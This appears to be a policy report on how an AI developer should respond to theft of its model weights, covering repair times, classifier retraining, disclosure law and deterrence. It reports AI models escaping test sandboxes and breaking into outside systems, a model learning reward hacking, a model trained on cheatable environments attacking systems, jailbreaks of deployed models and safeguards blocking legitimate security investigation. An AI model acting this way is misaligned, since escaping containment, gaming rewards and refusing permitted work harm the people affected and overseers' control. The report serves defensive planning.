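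Where the dates are known, the rival usually understood the object long before it put a useful response into service. British specialists worked out the mine's trigger in two days but needed months to treat the ships, and German engineers needed more than two years to put the magnetron into a night fighter. Manufacturing caused most of that delay. A rival with stolen weights can skip much of it, because the copy already works and the rival can test a weakness as soon as it finds one. The longer times in the table therefore probably overstate how long a software owner would have before a rival could use what it learned.

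All of these captures are famous, mainly because something came of them. Suppose armies make 100 captures, and ten lead to a countermeasure or a copy. If historians write about eight of those ten but only one in 20 of the other 90, a reader will find eight successes and four or five failures. Captures will seem to succeed nearly two-thirds of the time, when the true rate is one in ten.

Secrecy also biases the sample. The Walker case might still be unknown if his former wife had said nothing. The famous cases may therefore overstate how often a capture is useful and leave out some of the most damaging ones.

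The cases are also not independent. Three date from the Second World War, when governments spent almost without limit on countermeasures, and the same few countries recur. Some of the times depend on which event a historian counts. Copying the B-29 took 34 months measured to the first flight of the copy, the Tu-4, and about five years measured to its entry into service.

Cases chosen this way can show that something is possible, but they can't give an average or a probability. A responder can use the Shoeburyness mine to reject a plan that assumes any rival will need a year to find a weakness. The British specialists found one in two days, but that doesn't predict how long the next rival will take, because they had a complete mine to examine and their navy had built magnetic mines before.

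## What the developer can repair, and how long it takes

A developer can change the software on all its servers within hours, whereas the MiG-25 fleet needed years of workshop visits. Repair time depends mainly on where the weakness is. Staff can replace a password or a system prompt without changing the model. To fix a flaw in the weights, they have to train the model further and then test whatever the training changed.

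### Repairs from fastest to slowest

| Repair | What it can fix | Documented time |
|---|---|---|
| New credentials, keys and system prompts | Access that the intruder still has, and instructions that the intruder has read | 90 minutes for one access breach at Anthropic; no public figure for a whole company |
| Updated safeguard classifiers and monitoring | Harmful requests that the main model would answer | 16 hours to 18 days for a classifier; several weeks for monitoring |
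| Renewed post-training | Weak refusals and other faults in the model's conduct | No public figure; probably weeks to months |
| A newly trained model with a changed architecture | Weaknesses that a retrained version of the stolen model would inherit | No public figure; probably many months |

Changing the keys comes first because an intruder who is still in the network can steal the repaired system as well. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) reports that some of the intruders Google's security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025 used BRICKSTORM, a back door for network equipment that can't run ordinary security software. It routinely survives clean-up efforts and restarts. A developer that changed its keys without finding such a back door would probably lose the new ones too, as the US Navy did while Walker was still copying its key lists.

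Tightening security throughout a company takes months. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company began such an effort in early April 2026 and gave it priority over other work, including research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. The work would have been slower if Anthropic had also had to evict an intruder, but it knew of none.

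A safeguard classifier is quick to retrain because it can be very small. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor updates a classifier with 1.7 billion parameters. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and preparing at least 30 examples of it. AI agents then take five hours to write about 4,000 training examples and three hours to check them. Retraining takes another six hours, for a total of 16. Two of the six updates in the study needed eight more hours of training. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours for each threat.

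From April to June 2026, this system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The other threat used a language in which the agents wrote poor examples, and people took over after the system failed twice. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor. A frontier developer would probably test an update for longer before releasing it. In June 2026, Anthropic retrained a classifier for Fable 5 in at most 18 days, including a review with the American government.

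Both times leave out the search for weaknesses. Sangfor starts counting once an attack has appeared and staff have examples of it. After a theft there may be no examples, so the developer has to search its own copy of the model for the weaknesses that the rival is likely to find. Nobody has published how long that search takes, and the responder has to add it to the repair time.

Little public information exists on how long post-training repairs take. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards without properly doing its tasks. The company went back to a checkpoint from before the problem, losing three days of training, and changed the faulty environments. The repair was quick because Anthropic caught the fault while training was still under way. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month to rebuild the software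 around them and fix the faulty ones. A developer that finds a weakness in a released model would need to prepare new training, run it and test the result, so it should probably plan for at least several weeks.

No developer has said how long it takes to replace a model with one of a different architecture. The unreleased Anthropic model on METR's list gives a partial idea, since more than three months had passed since its training. The developer would also need time to design and train the new model and to write new serving code for it.

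### What stays lost

The developer cannot change the stolen copy, which keeps every ability it had on the day of the theft, including any the developer later removes from its own product. Blocking users or switching off features does little or nothing once a model's weights are public (Tech Policy Press, 2024), and the same is true when a rival runs a stolen copy privately.

The developer also can't take back know-how that the rival got from the weights or the training code. At most, the developer can move on to better methods and guard those more closely.

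The developer may be able to repair some of the exposure from memorised data. It can cancel a working password that the model has memorised, but it has no equivalent fix for a customer's medical history or a company's unpublished source code. The responder should therefore search the training data for passwords and other credentials that still work.

### Calculating the exposure window

The exposure window in days is D + R − A, or zero if that is negative, where D is the detection delay, R is the repair time and A is the rival's analysis time. The window is zero when the developer finishes the repair before the rival finds a weakness.

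Suppose the developer notices the theft after 14 days and needs another 45 to repair the weakness, while the rival needs 30 days from the theft to find it. The developer finishes the repair on day 59, so the rival can use the weakness for 29 days. If the developer notices only after 60 days, it finishes on day 105 and the rival has 75 days.

The 14 days in the first case happen to match the latest published median for how long intruders had been in a network. Kutscher reports that the median in Mandiant's investigations rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. But many of those intruders were criminals who wanted immediate results. The median for espionage was 122 days, and some BRICKSTORM intruders stayed for nearly 400. The table shows the length of the window for each of these delays if the rival needed 30 days.

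| Detection delay | Repair takes 1 day | Repair takes 45 days | Repair takes 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0 | 29 | 164 |
| 60 days | 31 | 75 | 210 |
| 122 days | 93 | 137 | 272 |
| 400 days | 371 | 415 | 550 |

If a developer took as long to notice a theft as is typical for espionage, cutting its repair time from 45 days to one would still leave it exposed for 93 days. If it kept the 45-day repair but noticed the theft after 14 days, it would be exposed for 29. A developer worried about theft by states should therefore spend more on noticing a theft than on speeding up its repairs, at least until its detection delay is shorter than the rival's analysis time.

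Mandiant's figures are an imperfect substitute for D. They count from the break-in, and an intruder may spend weeks in a network before finding the weights, so they may overstate the delay after the theft. They also leave out intrusions that nobody discovered, which biases them downward.

The analysis time is even less certain, because a rival has no reason to publish it. Thirty days is only an illustration. If the rival needed two days, as the British specialists did with the magnetic mine, the first window would be 57 days instead of 29. Each weakness has its own analysis and repair times, so a developer may close one window while another is still open.

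A late discovery also makes the inventory harder. Kutscher warns that many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days. If the developer discovers the theft on day 122, those logs go back only to day 32. If the rival needed 30 days to find a weakness, the logs would cover almost all of the time in which it could have used one, but they would not cover the theft itself.

### How long the pauses of 2026 lasted

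OpenAI and Anthropic both had to stop and repair parts of their work in the summer of 2026. Neither case involved stolen weights, but they give some real times for how quickly a frontier developer can halt its systems and how long it needs to restart them.

In July, OpenAI models in an internal test escaped their sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep them off the internet, and broke into Hugging Face. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not know for several days. That is a short delay by the standards of espionage, but a long one for a company detecting what its own models had done.

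OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records for similar cases. According to its account of the search, it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six runs. In those six, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems through an internet connection left open by mistake in an outside testing environment. About one run in 23,500 was affected, so a check of a few hundred would almost certainly have found none.

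| Company | What it stopped | When it restarted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research use of frontier models that could run code or use tools with internet access | A limited form "fairly quickly", the rest case by case |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | After two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | 28 August, more than a month after the incident became public |
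| Anthropic | Its own cyber tests of unreleased models | After a brief pause |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models | By 31 August |
| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Most after several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |

The first two rows come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and the third from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The Anthropic rows come from its August post. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) and Fortune (2026) also reported the pauses but relied on the companies' announcements, so nobody outside the companies has confirmed the dates.

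OpenAI halted the riskiest work immediately, then examined each kind of work separately before letting it resume. On 18 August, a significant number of tasks involving Astra still had to be moved to safer systems. A developer that lost its weights would probably follow the same pattern, restoring most services within weeks and the most sensitive ones much later.

The repairs were expensive. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation alone had probably cost $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models, which now uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, they should pause the activity.

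Repairs after a theft would probably take longer than these did. Both companies were fixing the systems around their models, such as sandboxes and monitors, and could decide for themselves when the result was good enough. After a theft, they would have to do similar work to get the intruder out, and also look for weaknesses in a model that customers were using.

### Does retraining remove a weakness or move it?

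The usual repair is adversarial training. The model may learn to handle the attacks used in training but still fail against slightly different ones, which a rival with the old weights could look for next.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested this on models that score text, including some that rank search results and others that grade a language model's answers during post-training. These models make a good test because failures are easy to recognise. For example, an attack has worked if an irrelevant passage outscores a relevant one.

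Training against one type of attack often gave little protection against another. For instance, a model trained to withstand swapped words could still fail when somebody inserted a whole sentence. Training against several types together worked better, and sometimes protected against a given type better than training against that type alone. On this evidence, a developer that finds one weakness should train against a broad set of attacks instead of just the one it found.

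Tamber and colleagues also found that testing a repair with too few attempts makes it look more robust than it is. Their attacks could try 256 altered texts in each of up to 512 rounds, more than 130,000 in all. A rival with a copy of the weights can make as many attempts as its computers allow, so a developer should test its repairs with at least as much effort.

*destroR* (2025), a study of models for the Bangla language, reports a more hopeful result. Training against one attack also made others less successful, perhaps because the attacks exploit similar patterns. Training against all of them together worked best, but the strongest attack still succeeded 51.7 percent of the time, down from 56.2 percent with narrower training. The study has not yet measured how often the attacks worked before any training, so the total benefit is unknown.

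Classifiers have the same problem with unfamiliar attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested a widely used classifier on three kinds of jailbreaks, inputs that get around a model's safeguards. The classifier caught 50 percent of one kind, 20 percent of another and 12 percent of the third.

Ming and colleagues' records show what happens when a developer keeps updating a classifier. They scored each version from 0 to 100, counting both the harmful requests it missed and the harmless ones it blocked. The table covers three of their six threats.

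| Threat | Original version | Just before its own update | Just after its own update | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Each update countered the threat it targeted, and later updates did not undo that protection. The updates did much less against other threats. Five of them raised the score for mathematical disguises by only about 11 points, while the sixth, which targeted those disguises, raised it by 28. In these tests, retraining removed the known weakness without creating new ones, but it left most of the unknown ones in place. A rival that has prepared several attacks could switch to one the developer hasn't found.

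To preserve earlier repairs, Sangfor retrains from the same starting point each time, using examples from every threat so far. It releases an update only if the update scores at least 95 on the new threat and lowers no earlier score by more than 5 points. A developer repairing a stolen model could use a similar rule for its classifiers, though a pass mark of 95 may be too low for the most dangerous requests.

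Rapid updates also carry a risk. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers can corrupt the examples a rapidly updated classifier learns from, so that it blocks harmless requests or lets harmful ones through. Ming and colleagues kept a human check at the start of each update to make this harder, and a responder should not remove it, even under pressure to save two hours.

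The evidence on post-training at frontier developers comes from the developers themselves. OpenAI says that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of the requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a rival who keeps trying could still succeed. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting through, eight attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. The comparison is also between two different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the new refusal training.

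Another OpenAI test recreates the conditions of the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that OpenAI reduced a known fault. It is weaker evidence about faults OpenAI hasn't discovered, because the company built the test around one it already knew about.

In its assessment of the summer's incidents, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had also failed to reveal such severe misbehaviour. It has since added tests for that behaviour, but a retrained model that passes every test may still have a serious weakness. The developer should be suspicious if outside testers find one quickly.

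Rushed post-training can also make a model worse. During its month-long freeze, Anthropic found faults in more than 10 percent of the environments it was using. To see what such faults do, it trained a model on 80 environments where the model could cheat. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to get a better score. A developer that rushed out new environments after a theft could fix the model's refusals but introduce a problem of this kind.

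### Withdraw, restrict or replace

During the repair, the developer can withdraw the model from service, keep it running with restrictions, or try to release its successor sooner. The choice depends on how much harm the known weaknesses could do.

Anthropic's proposed system for rating jailbreaks could help. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to discover. After a theft, the responder would have to judge ease of discovery differently, because a jailbreak that customers would almost never find by trial and error may be easy to calculate from the weights.

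Withdrawing a model is the fastest way to protect the service, and Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released on 9 June 2026, shows what this involves. Three days after the release, the American government barred foreign nationals from using the models, after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the ban.

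The new classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also flags harmless programming requests more often, and these then go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic argued that the technique was never very dangerous because much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports that the company said it had seen no evidence of a broad jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, customers lost the model for almost three weeks because of a minor flaw.

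The law firm Steptoe described how companies that had built their work around a single model lost it without warning and with no date for its return. Withdrawing a model after a theft would be more galling, because paying customers would lose it while the rival kept its copy. Withdrawal makes sense only if the rival could use a weakness against the service or the people who rely on it. It fails if the same attacks work on the older model that replaces it, or if it drives customers to products with weaker safeguards.

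Restrictions cost less and give the developer time to look for weaknesses. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends several for AI incidents in general, according to Tech Policy Press. A developer can block suspicious users, admit only approved ones, limit how many requests each user can send, switch off some features, or forbid certain uses.

Limits on requests are much less useful after a theft, because a rival that has practised exploiting a weakness on its own copy may need only one request to exploit it in the developer's model. A list of approved users is stronger, because the rival has to get onto the list before it can send that request. The vetting has to catch fraudulent applicants, since Chinese laboratories have already opened tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts with Anthropic.

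OpenAI is using this approach for Astra, though not because of a theft. It gives the model's most advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers, then to more defenders through an access programme. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky. OpenAI expects these measures to interrupt some legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

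Restrictions can even hinder the response. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable blocked its attempts to reverse-engineer the attackers' software because they treated the work as an attack. The company used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News. Before tightening its safeguards after a theft, a developer should make sure that its own investigators and its customers' security staff can bypass them. If an approved account exploits a weakness on its first attempt, the restrictions have probably failed, since this suggests that somebody practised on a copy of the model.

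The exposure window helps the developer choose between restricting the model and withdrawing it. If the developer discovers the theft after 14 days and expects the rival to need 30, it has 16 days left. It could run the model with restrictions while it updates the classifiers, and withdraw the model if they aren't ready in time. If it discovers the theft after 122 days, it should assume that the rival has had a usable weakness for about three months. Withdrawing any feature with a severe weakness at once would then be safer, as would checking the logs for signs that somebody has already exploited the weakness.

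A successor trained from scratch would share fewer of the stolen model's weaknesses than a retrained model would, but it is the hardest of the three options to speed up. In August OpenAI slowed Astra's development and release because of its cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a leading laboratory had committed to holding back a model of its own for that reason. OpenAI needed more than three weeks, from 7 August to 1 September, to conclude that its safeguards were good enough for a release. If it had skipped that work to replace a stolen model sooner, it would have released a more dangerous model with weaker safeguards.

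Building the successor also takes people away from the rest of the response. During its security effort, Anthropic moved researchers from training new models to working on safeguards and security. A developer that did the reverse after a theft would leave its network less secure while it built a model even more worth stealing. It should stop rushing the successor if attacks it found on the old model still work on the new one, if staff ask to shorten the safety tests, or if the new weights are on machines nobody has yet cleared of the intruder.

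## Reporting the theft and acting against the holder of the copy

A developer can start most repairs without telling anyone why, but part of the defence depends on outsiders. Only the makers of an operating system can patch it, and only governments can prosecute a thief or restrict a rival's supply of chips. The developer has to decide early whom to tell, and in some places the law requires it to notify certain parties.

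### When the law requires a report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, regulate developers of frontier models. Neither requires a developer to report the theft of its weights unless the theft leads to serious harm. Under the Californian law, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers must report "critical safety incidents", which include unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or copying of them, that "results in death or bodily injury". New York's definition, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, uses the same words.

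A theft could also become reportable if it contributed to a catastrophe, which both laws define as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. A cyberattack counts only if a model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. If foreign intelligence officers directed a stolen model in an attack that caused more than $1 billion in property damage but injured nobody, the developer would probably not have to report it.

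New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. An earlier version of its RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, required developers to report a theft of weights if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". If a government stole a model that was good at cyberattacks, the theft might have met that test on the day it happened. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that aligned key definitions with California's, then signed the final version in March 2026.

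The European Union is stricter, at least with companies that have signed its code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act defines serious incidents by their consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so theft alone probably doesn't count. The code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, lists the exfiltration of weights among serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a deadline for reporting it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, but Meta refused.

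| Rule | Does theft alone trigger a report? | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably not | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for signatories | Normally 5 days for the first report | The AI Office |
| California SB 53 | No | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
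| New York RAISE Act | No | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

Suppose a developer discovers a theft on day 14 and learns on day 200 that someone has used the copy to injure a person. If the developer has signed the European code, it would have to report by day 19. The deadline would be day 203 in New York and day 215 in California.

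Both states also require developers to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, this requirement covers only critical safety incidents, so after a theft it would not apply until the copy had already hurt someone. A developer that expected an attack would still have good reason to warn the authorities.

The state laws require large developers to publish a description of how they secure unreleased weights, and prohibit them from making materially misleading statements about whether they follow it. A large developer could therefore stay silent about a theft, but it could not falsely claim to have followed its published security rules.

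Securities rules may require more openness than the AI laws. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to sell shares to the public. Under American rules adopted in 2023, a listed company must publicly disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The theft of a leading model would very likely be material. The Attorney General can allow a delay if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety.

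### Telling others early or waiting

A report to a regulator can stay confidential. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, New York under *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026). The developer still has to decide whether to warn customers, other laboratories and the public.

The main reason to warn others early is to let them protect themselves. In December 2020 the security firm FireEye announced that intruders had stolen the tools it used to test its customers' defences, and published more than 300 countermeasures to help other organisations detect or block the tools. Its investigation of the breach then uncovered the SolarWinds back door, which it made public five days after the announcement. If FireEye had repaired its own network and said nothing, thousands of other organisations would have gone on using the compromised software.

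OpenAI made the opposite choice after an intruder took details about GPT-4 in 2023. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that the company had told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. OpenAI may have been right, but outsiders could not test its judgement, and other laboratories had no reason to check whether the same person had entered their networks.

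Waiting to announce a theft can help the investigation. Intruders who know they have been noticed can erase evidence and switch to a route that nobody has found. The rival also learns from an announcement which theft the owner knows about, and may be able to infer which ones it has missed. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a recording device in a conference room, then put a camera there before making the discovery public. The camera filmed an engineer checking behind the television where the device had been, according to the FBI's account in Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. He would have been much less likely to return if OpenAI had announced the discovery first.

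Whether keeping the theft secret lengthens the exposure window depends on who has to make the repair. In the earlier example, an owner who noticed the theft after 14 days had an exposure window of 29 days. The window stays at 29 days if the owner can make the repair quietly on its own servers, but it grows to 50 days if customers have to make the repair and the owner waits three weeks to tell them.

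A reasonable compromise is to privately warn the government and the people who can make repairs, then tell the public when most repairs are ready. The developer should set a date for the public announcement in advance, because a company can always find another reason to wait. It should announce the theft immediately if somebody starts using the stolen model against people who haven't been warned.

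Private warnings become harder to keep secret as more people receive them. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states share confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would help other states respond, but it would also give a rival another place to look for the reports. The developer can reduce this risk by leaving out technical detail, since California and New York ask only for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model.

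### Finding the same flaws first

If the stolen model is good at finding flaws in software, the owner can use its own copy to look for the same flaws. It would start with the programs a rival would most want to attack, confirm each flaw the model finds, and privately tell the program's makers so they can write a patch for users to install. The owner can also use a newer model than the rival has and ask software companies for source code the rival may not be able to get.

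Anthropic has already tried this on a large scale, though not because of a theft. In April 2026 it gave large technology companies and maintainers of important free software access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, instead of releasing the model generally. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched when it announced the programme. Some of the delay was unavoidable, because people had to check each report and write a fix that didn't break anything else.

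Well-staffed projects can fix many flaws quickly. Mozilla said later that month that one new version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program could handle far fewer. After a theft, the developer should therefore offer such volunteers help from engineers as well as access to its model.

Users also have to install the patches. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained hacking tools from America's National Security Agency and began publishing them in 2016. The agency warned Microsoft about a flaw in Windows that one of the tools exploited, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. The group published the tool a month later. On 12 May, the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers whose owners had not installed the patch. Attackers can also use a patch to find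 the flaw it fixes, by comparing the old and new versions of the program.

Finding and patching most of the flaws may not be enough. Suppose a model can find 100 flaws in a program, the owner patches 90 of them, and the rival finds 20. If both sets are random, about two of the rival's flaws will still work, and the chance that at least one does is about 90 percent. The owner's odds may be better than this, because two copies of a model tend to find the same flaws first. But a rival that had the copy for months before the owner noticed the theft may already have used the best ones.

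The search should include the developer's own network. Researchers from Hacktron AI used a model from Anthropic when they broke into OpenAI's internal systems in July 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. OpenAI had time to respond because the researchers told it what they had found. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company had not regularly checked its internal tools for security problems. OpenAI said it now does.

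### What prosecutions and takedowns could undo

The best-documented criminal case about stolen AI technology concerns know-how rather than model weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began uploading confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022, according to the indictment described in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer.

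Google noticed some of Ding's uploads in December 2023, more than 18 months after the first. He told an internal investigator that he had only wanted evidence of his work and didn't plan to leave, according to court documents cited in ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. He soon booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. FBI agents arrested him in California in March 2024. Prosecutors first alleged that he had taken more than 500 files and later raised the number to more than 1,000, so even a criminal investigation took time to establish how much was taken.

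In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not prove that Ding knew or intended, at the time of the thefts, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Ding applied to a Chinese government-backed talent programme only later in 2023. A responder should not expect a court to find that a state was behind a theft, even when the thief has obvious ties to the country.

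The judge sentenced Ding to one day short of 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

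The prosecution punished Ding and let investigators search his house and account. It could not remove the knowledge of anyone in China who had already read the files. The verdict came 44 months after the first upload, and after that long, most of the lead a rival gained from stolen weights would be gone.

The case against the OpenAI engineer moved much faster. On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department announced that it had charged Abdulrahman Alfozan with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. FBI agents had arrested him nine days after OpenAI found the device. The FBI alleges that he hid it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. According to Reuters, a court filing also alleges that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for an AI venture. No court has ruled on these claims, and his lawyers did not respond to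 Reuters.

The charge carries up to five years in prison, according to The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device*. Investigators couldn't read the device's encrypted storage at first. Seizing the device may have prevented the loss altogether if it held the only recordings, but a conviction wouldn't retrieve a copy that somebody had already received. OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or copied weights, source code or customer data.

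After the LLaMA leak of 2023, Meta had nobody to prosecute. Its takedown requests made the files harder to find but couldn't stop people from sharing them. The legal basis for these requests was also uncertain. Takedown requests normally rely on copyright, which in the United States protects only works with a human author, and the numbers in a weight file come from a training program. In July 2023, Meta released a better model, Llama 2, for most commercial uses, which left the leaked files with little value.

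A rival state would ignore a takedown request. Such requests would become useful if the state's copy leaked, because removing the weights from popular sites would at least slow down less capable criminals.

### Sanctions, chips and promises

A government can impose sanctions without convincing a jury. On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, along with the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. It acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, according to Report's *США ввели санкции против пяти структур, связанных с гражданином Китая* (2026). The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake.

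MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan and said it had received no warning. The sanctions may include frozen American assets and banking restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). China's commerce ministry called them "egregious" and threatened unspecified countermeasures, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

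Sanctions of this kind could make investors more careful about founders who advertise a former employer's secrets. They would have much less effect on an intelligence service, which doesn't need American banks or foreign investors. They also came late, almost three years after Ding left Google. To deter the commercial use of stolen weights, a government would have to identify the companies using them while the model was still valuable.

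Restricting the supply of chips limits how much work the rival can get from a copy. In the earlier estimate for a model the size of Kimi K2.5, a million agents needed about 32,000 accelerators. If export controls left the rival with 8,000 to spare, it could run about 250,000 agents. This limit would matter a great deal for AI research but would barely affect a small team looking for software flaws, which would need only a few servers that the rival probably already owns.

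Chip controls also work only if they are in place before the theft. A later ban does not affect chips the rival has already bought, and the rival may be able to rent others in a third country. Governments can ask cloud companies to check who their large customers are, though a front company might pass the check. Over time, controls encourage the rival to develop its own chips. Business Today notes that Chinese companies are increasingly exploring domestic alternatives.

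Governments can also negotiate, but asking for the weights back isn't worth much effort, since they couldn't check that no copies remained. A promise not to publish the weights would be easier to check, because the owner could recognise its model if it appeared online. Both governments might want that promise, since neither would gain from criminals having the model.

In September 2015, after the United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking and threatened sanctions, the two countries agreed not to steal trade secrets through cyberattacks for commercial gain. FireEye found that known intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply by 2016. But the decline began about a year before the agreement, so other causes probably contributed. American officials also later accused China of breaking its promise. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage for national security, which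 a state could claim was its reason for copying a model.

### Threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher kind of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that no major power would simply let a rival build an AI system capable of dominating everyone else. It could sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks on the training run and, if those failed, with attacks on the data centres or their power supply. If every power expects this, none should try to race ahead alone. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

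They were writing mainly about states that build such a system, but after a theft the owner's government could similarly warn the rival that it would disrupt any data centre that used the stolen model to speed up AI research beyond a certain point. The threat would be most believable against a very large installation, which is hard to hide and expensive to replace.

Attacking the rival's servers would be nearly useless against the copy itself, because the rival can keep the weights on a few storage drives elsewhere and load them onto other machines. Nor would an attack stop small uses, such as searching for software flaws, which would be too easy to move and too hard to find.

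Even large projects may be hard to judge from outside. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states cannot reliably see how close their rivals are to superintelligence. A state might miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. A theft makes this problem worse, because a data centre running the stolen model looks much like one running the rival's own, and the number of chips inside doesn't show how fast research is advancing.

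The most serious objection is that the rival might treat a cyberattack on a data centre as an act of war and escalate, especially if the same building served hospitals or the armed forces. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that governments agree in advance on which responses count as more severe, and build large data centres away from cities. These measures could limit the damage, but they would take years to arrange and would not be ready when a developer discovered a theft.

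Making threats also encourages others to make them. If the United States attacked a Chinese data centre over a stolen model, China could cite the same reasoning to attack an American one that was training the next model. The owner probably has more large data centres to lose than the rival, so sabotage seems a poor response to the theft of today's models. Sabotage would become more tempting if a stolen model could make research many times faster, because the rival could then overtake the owner before sanctions or chip controls had much effect.
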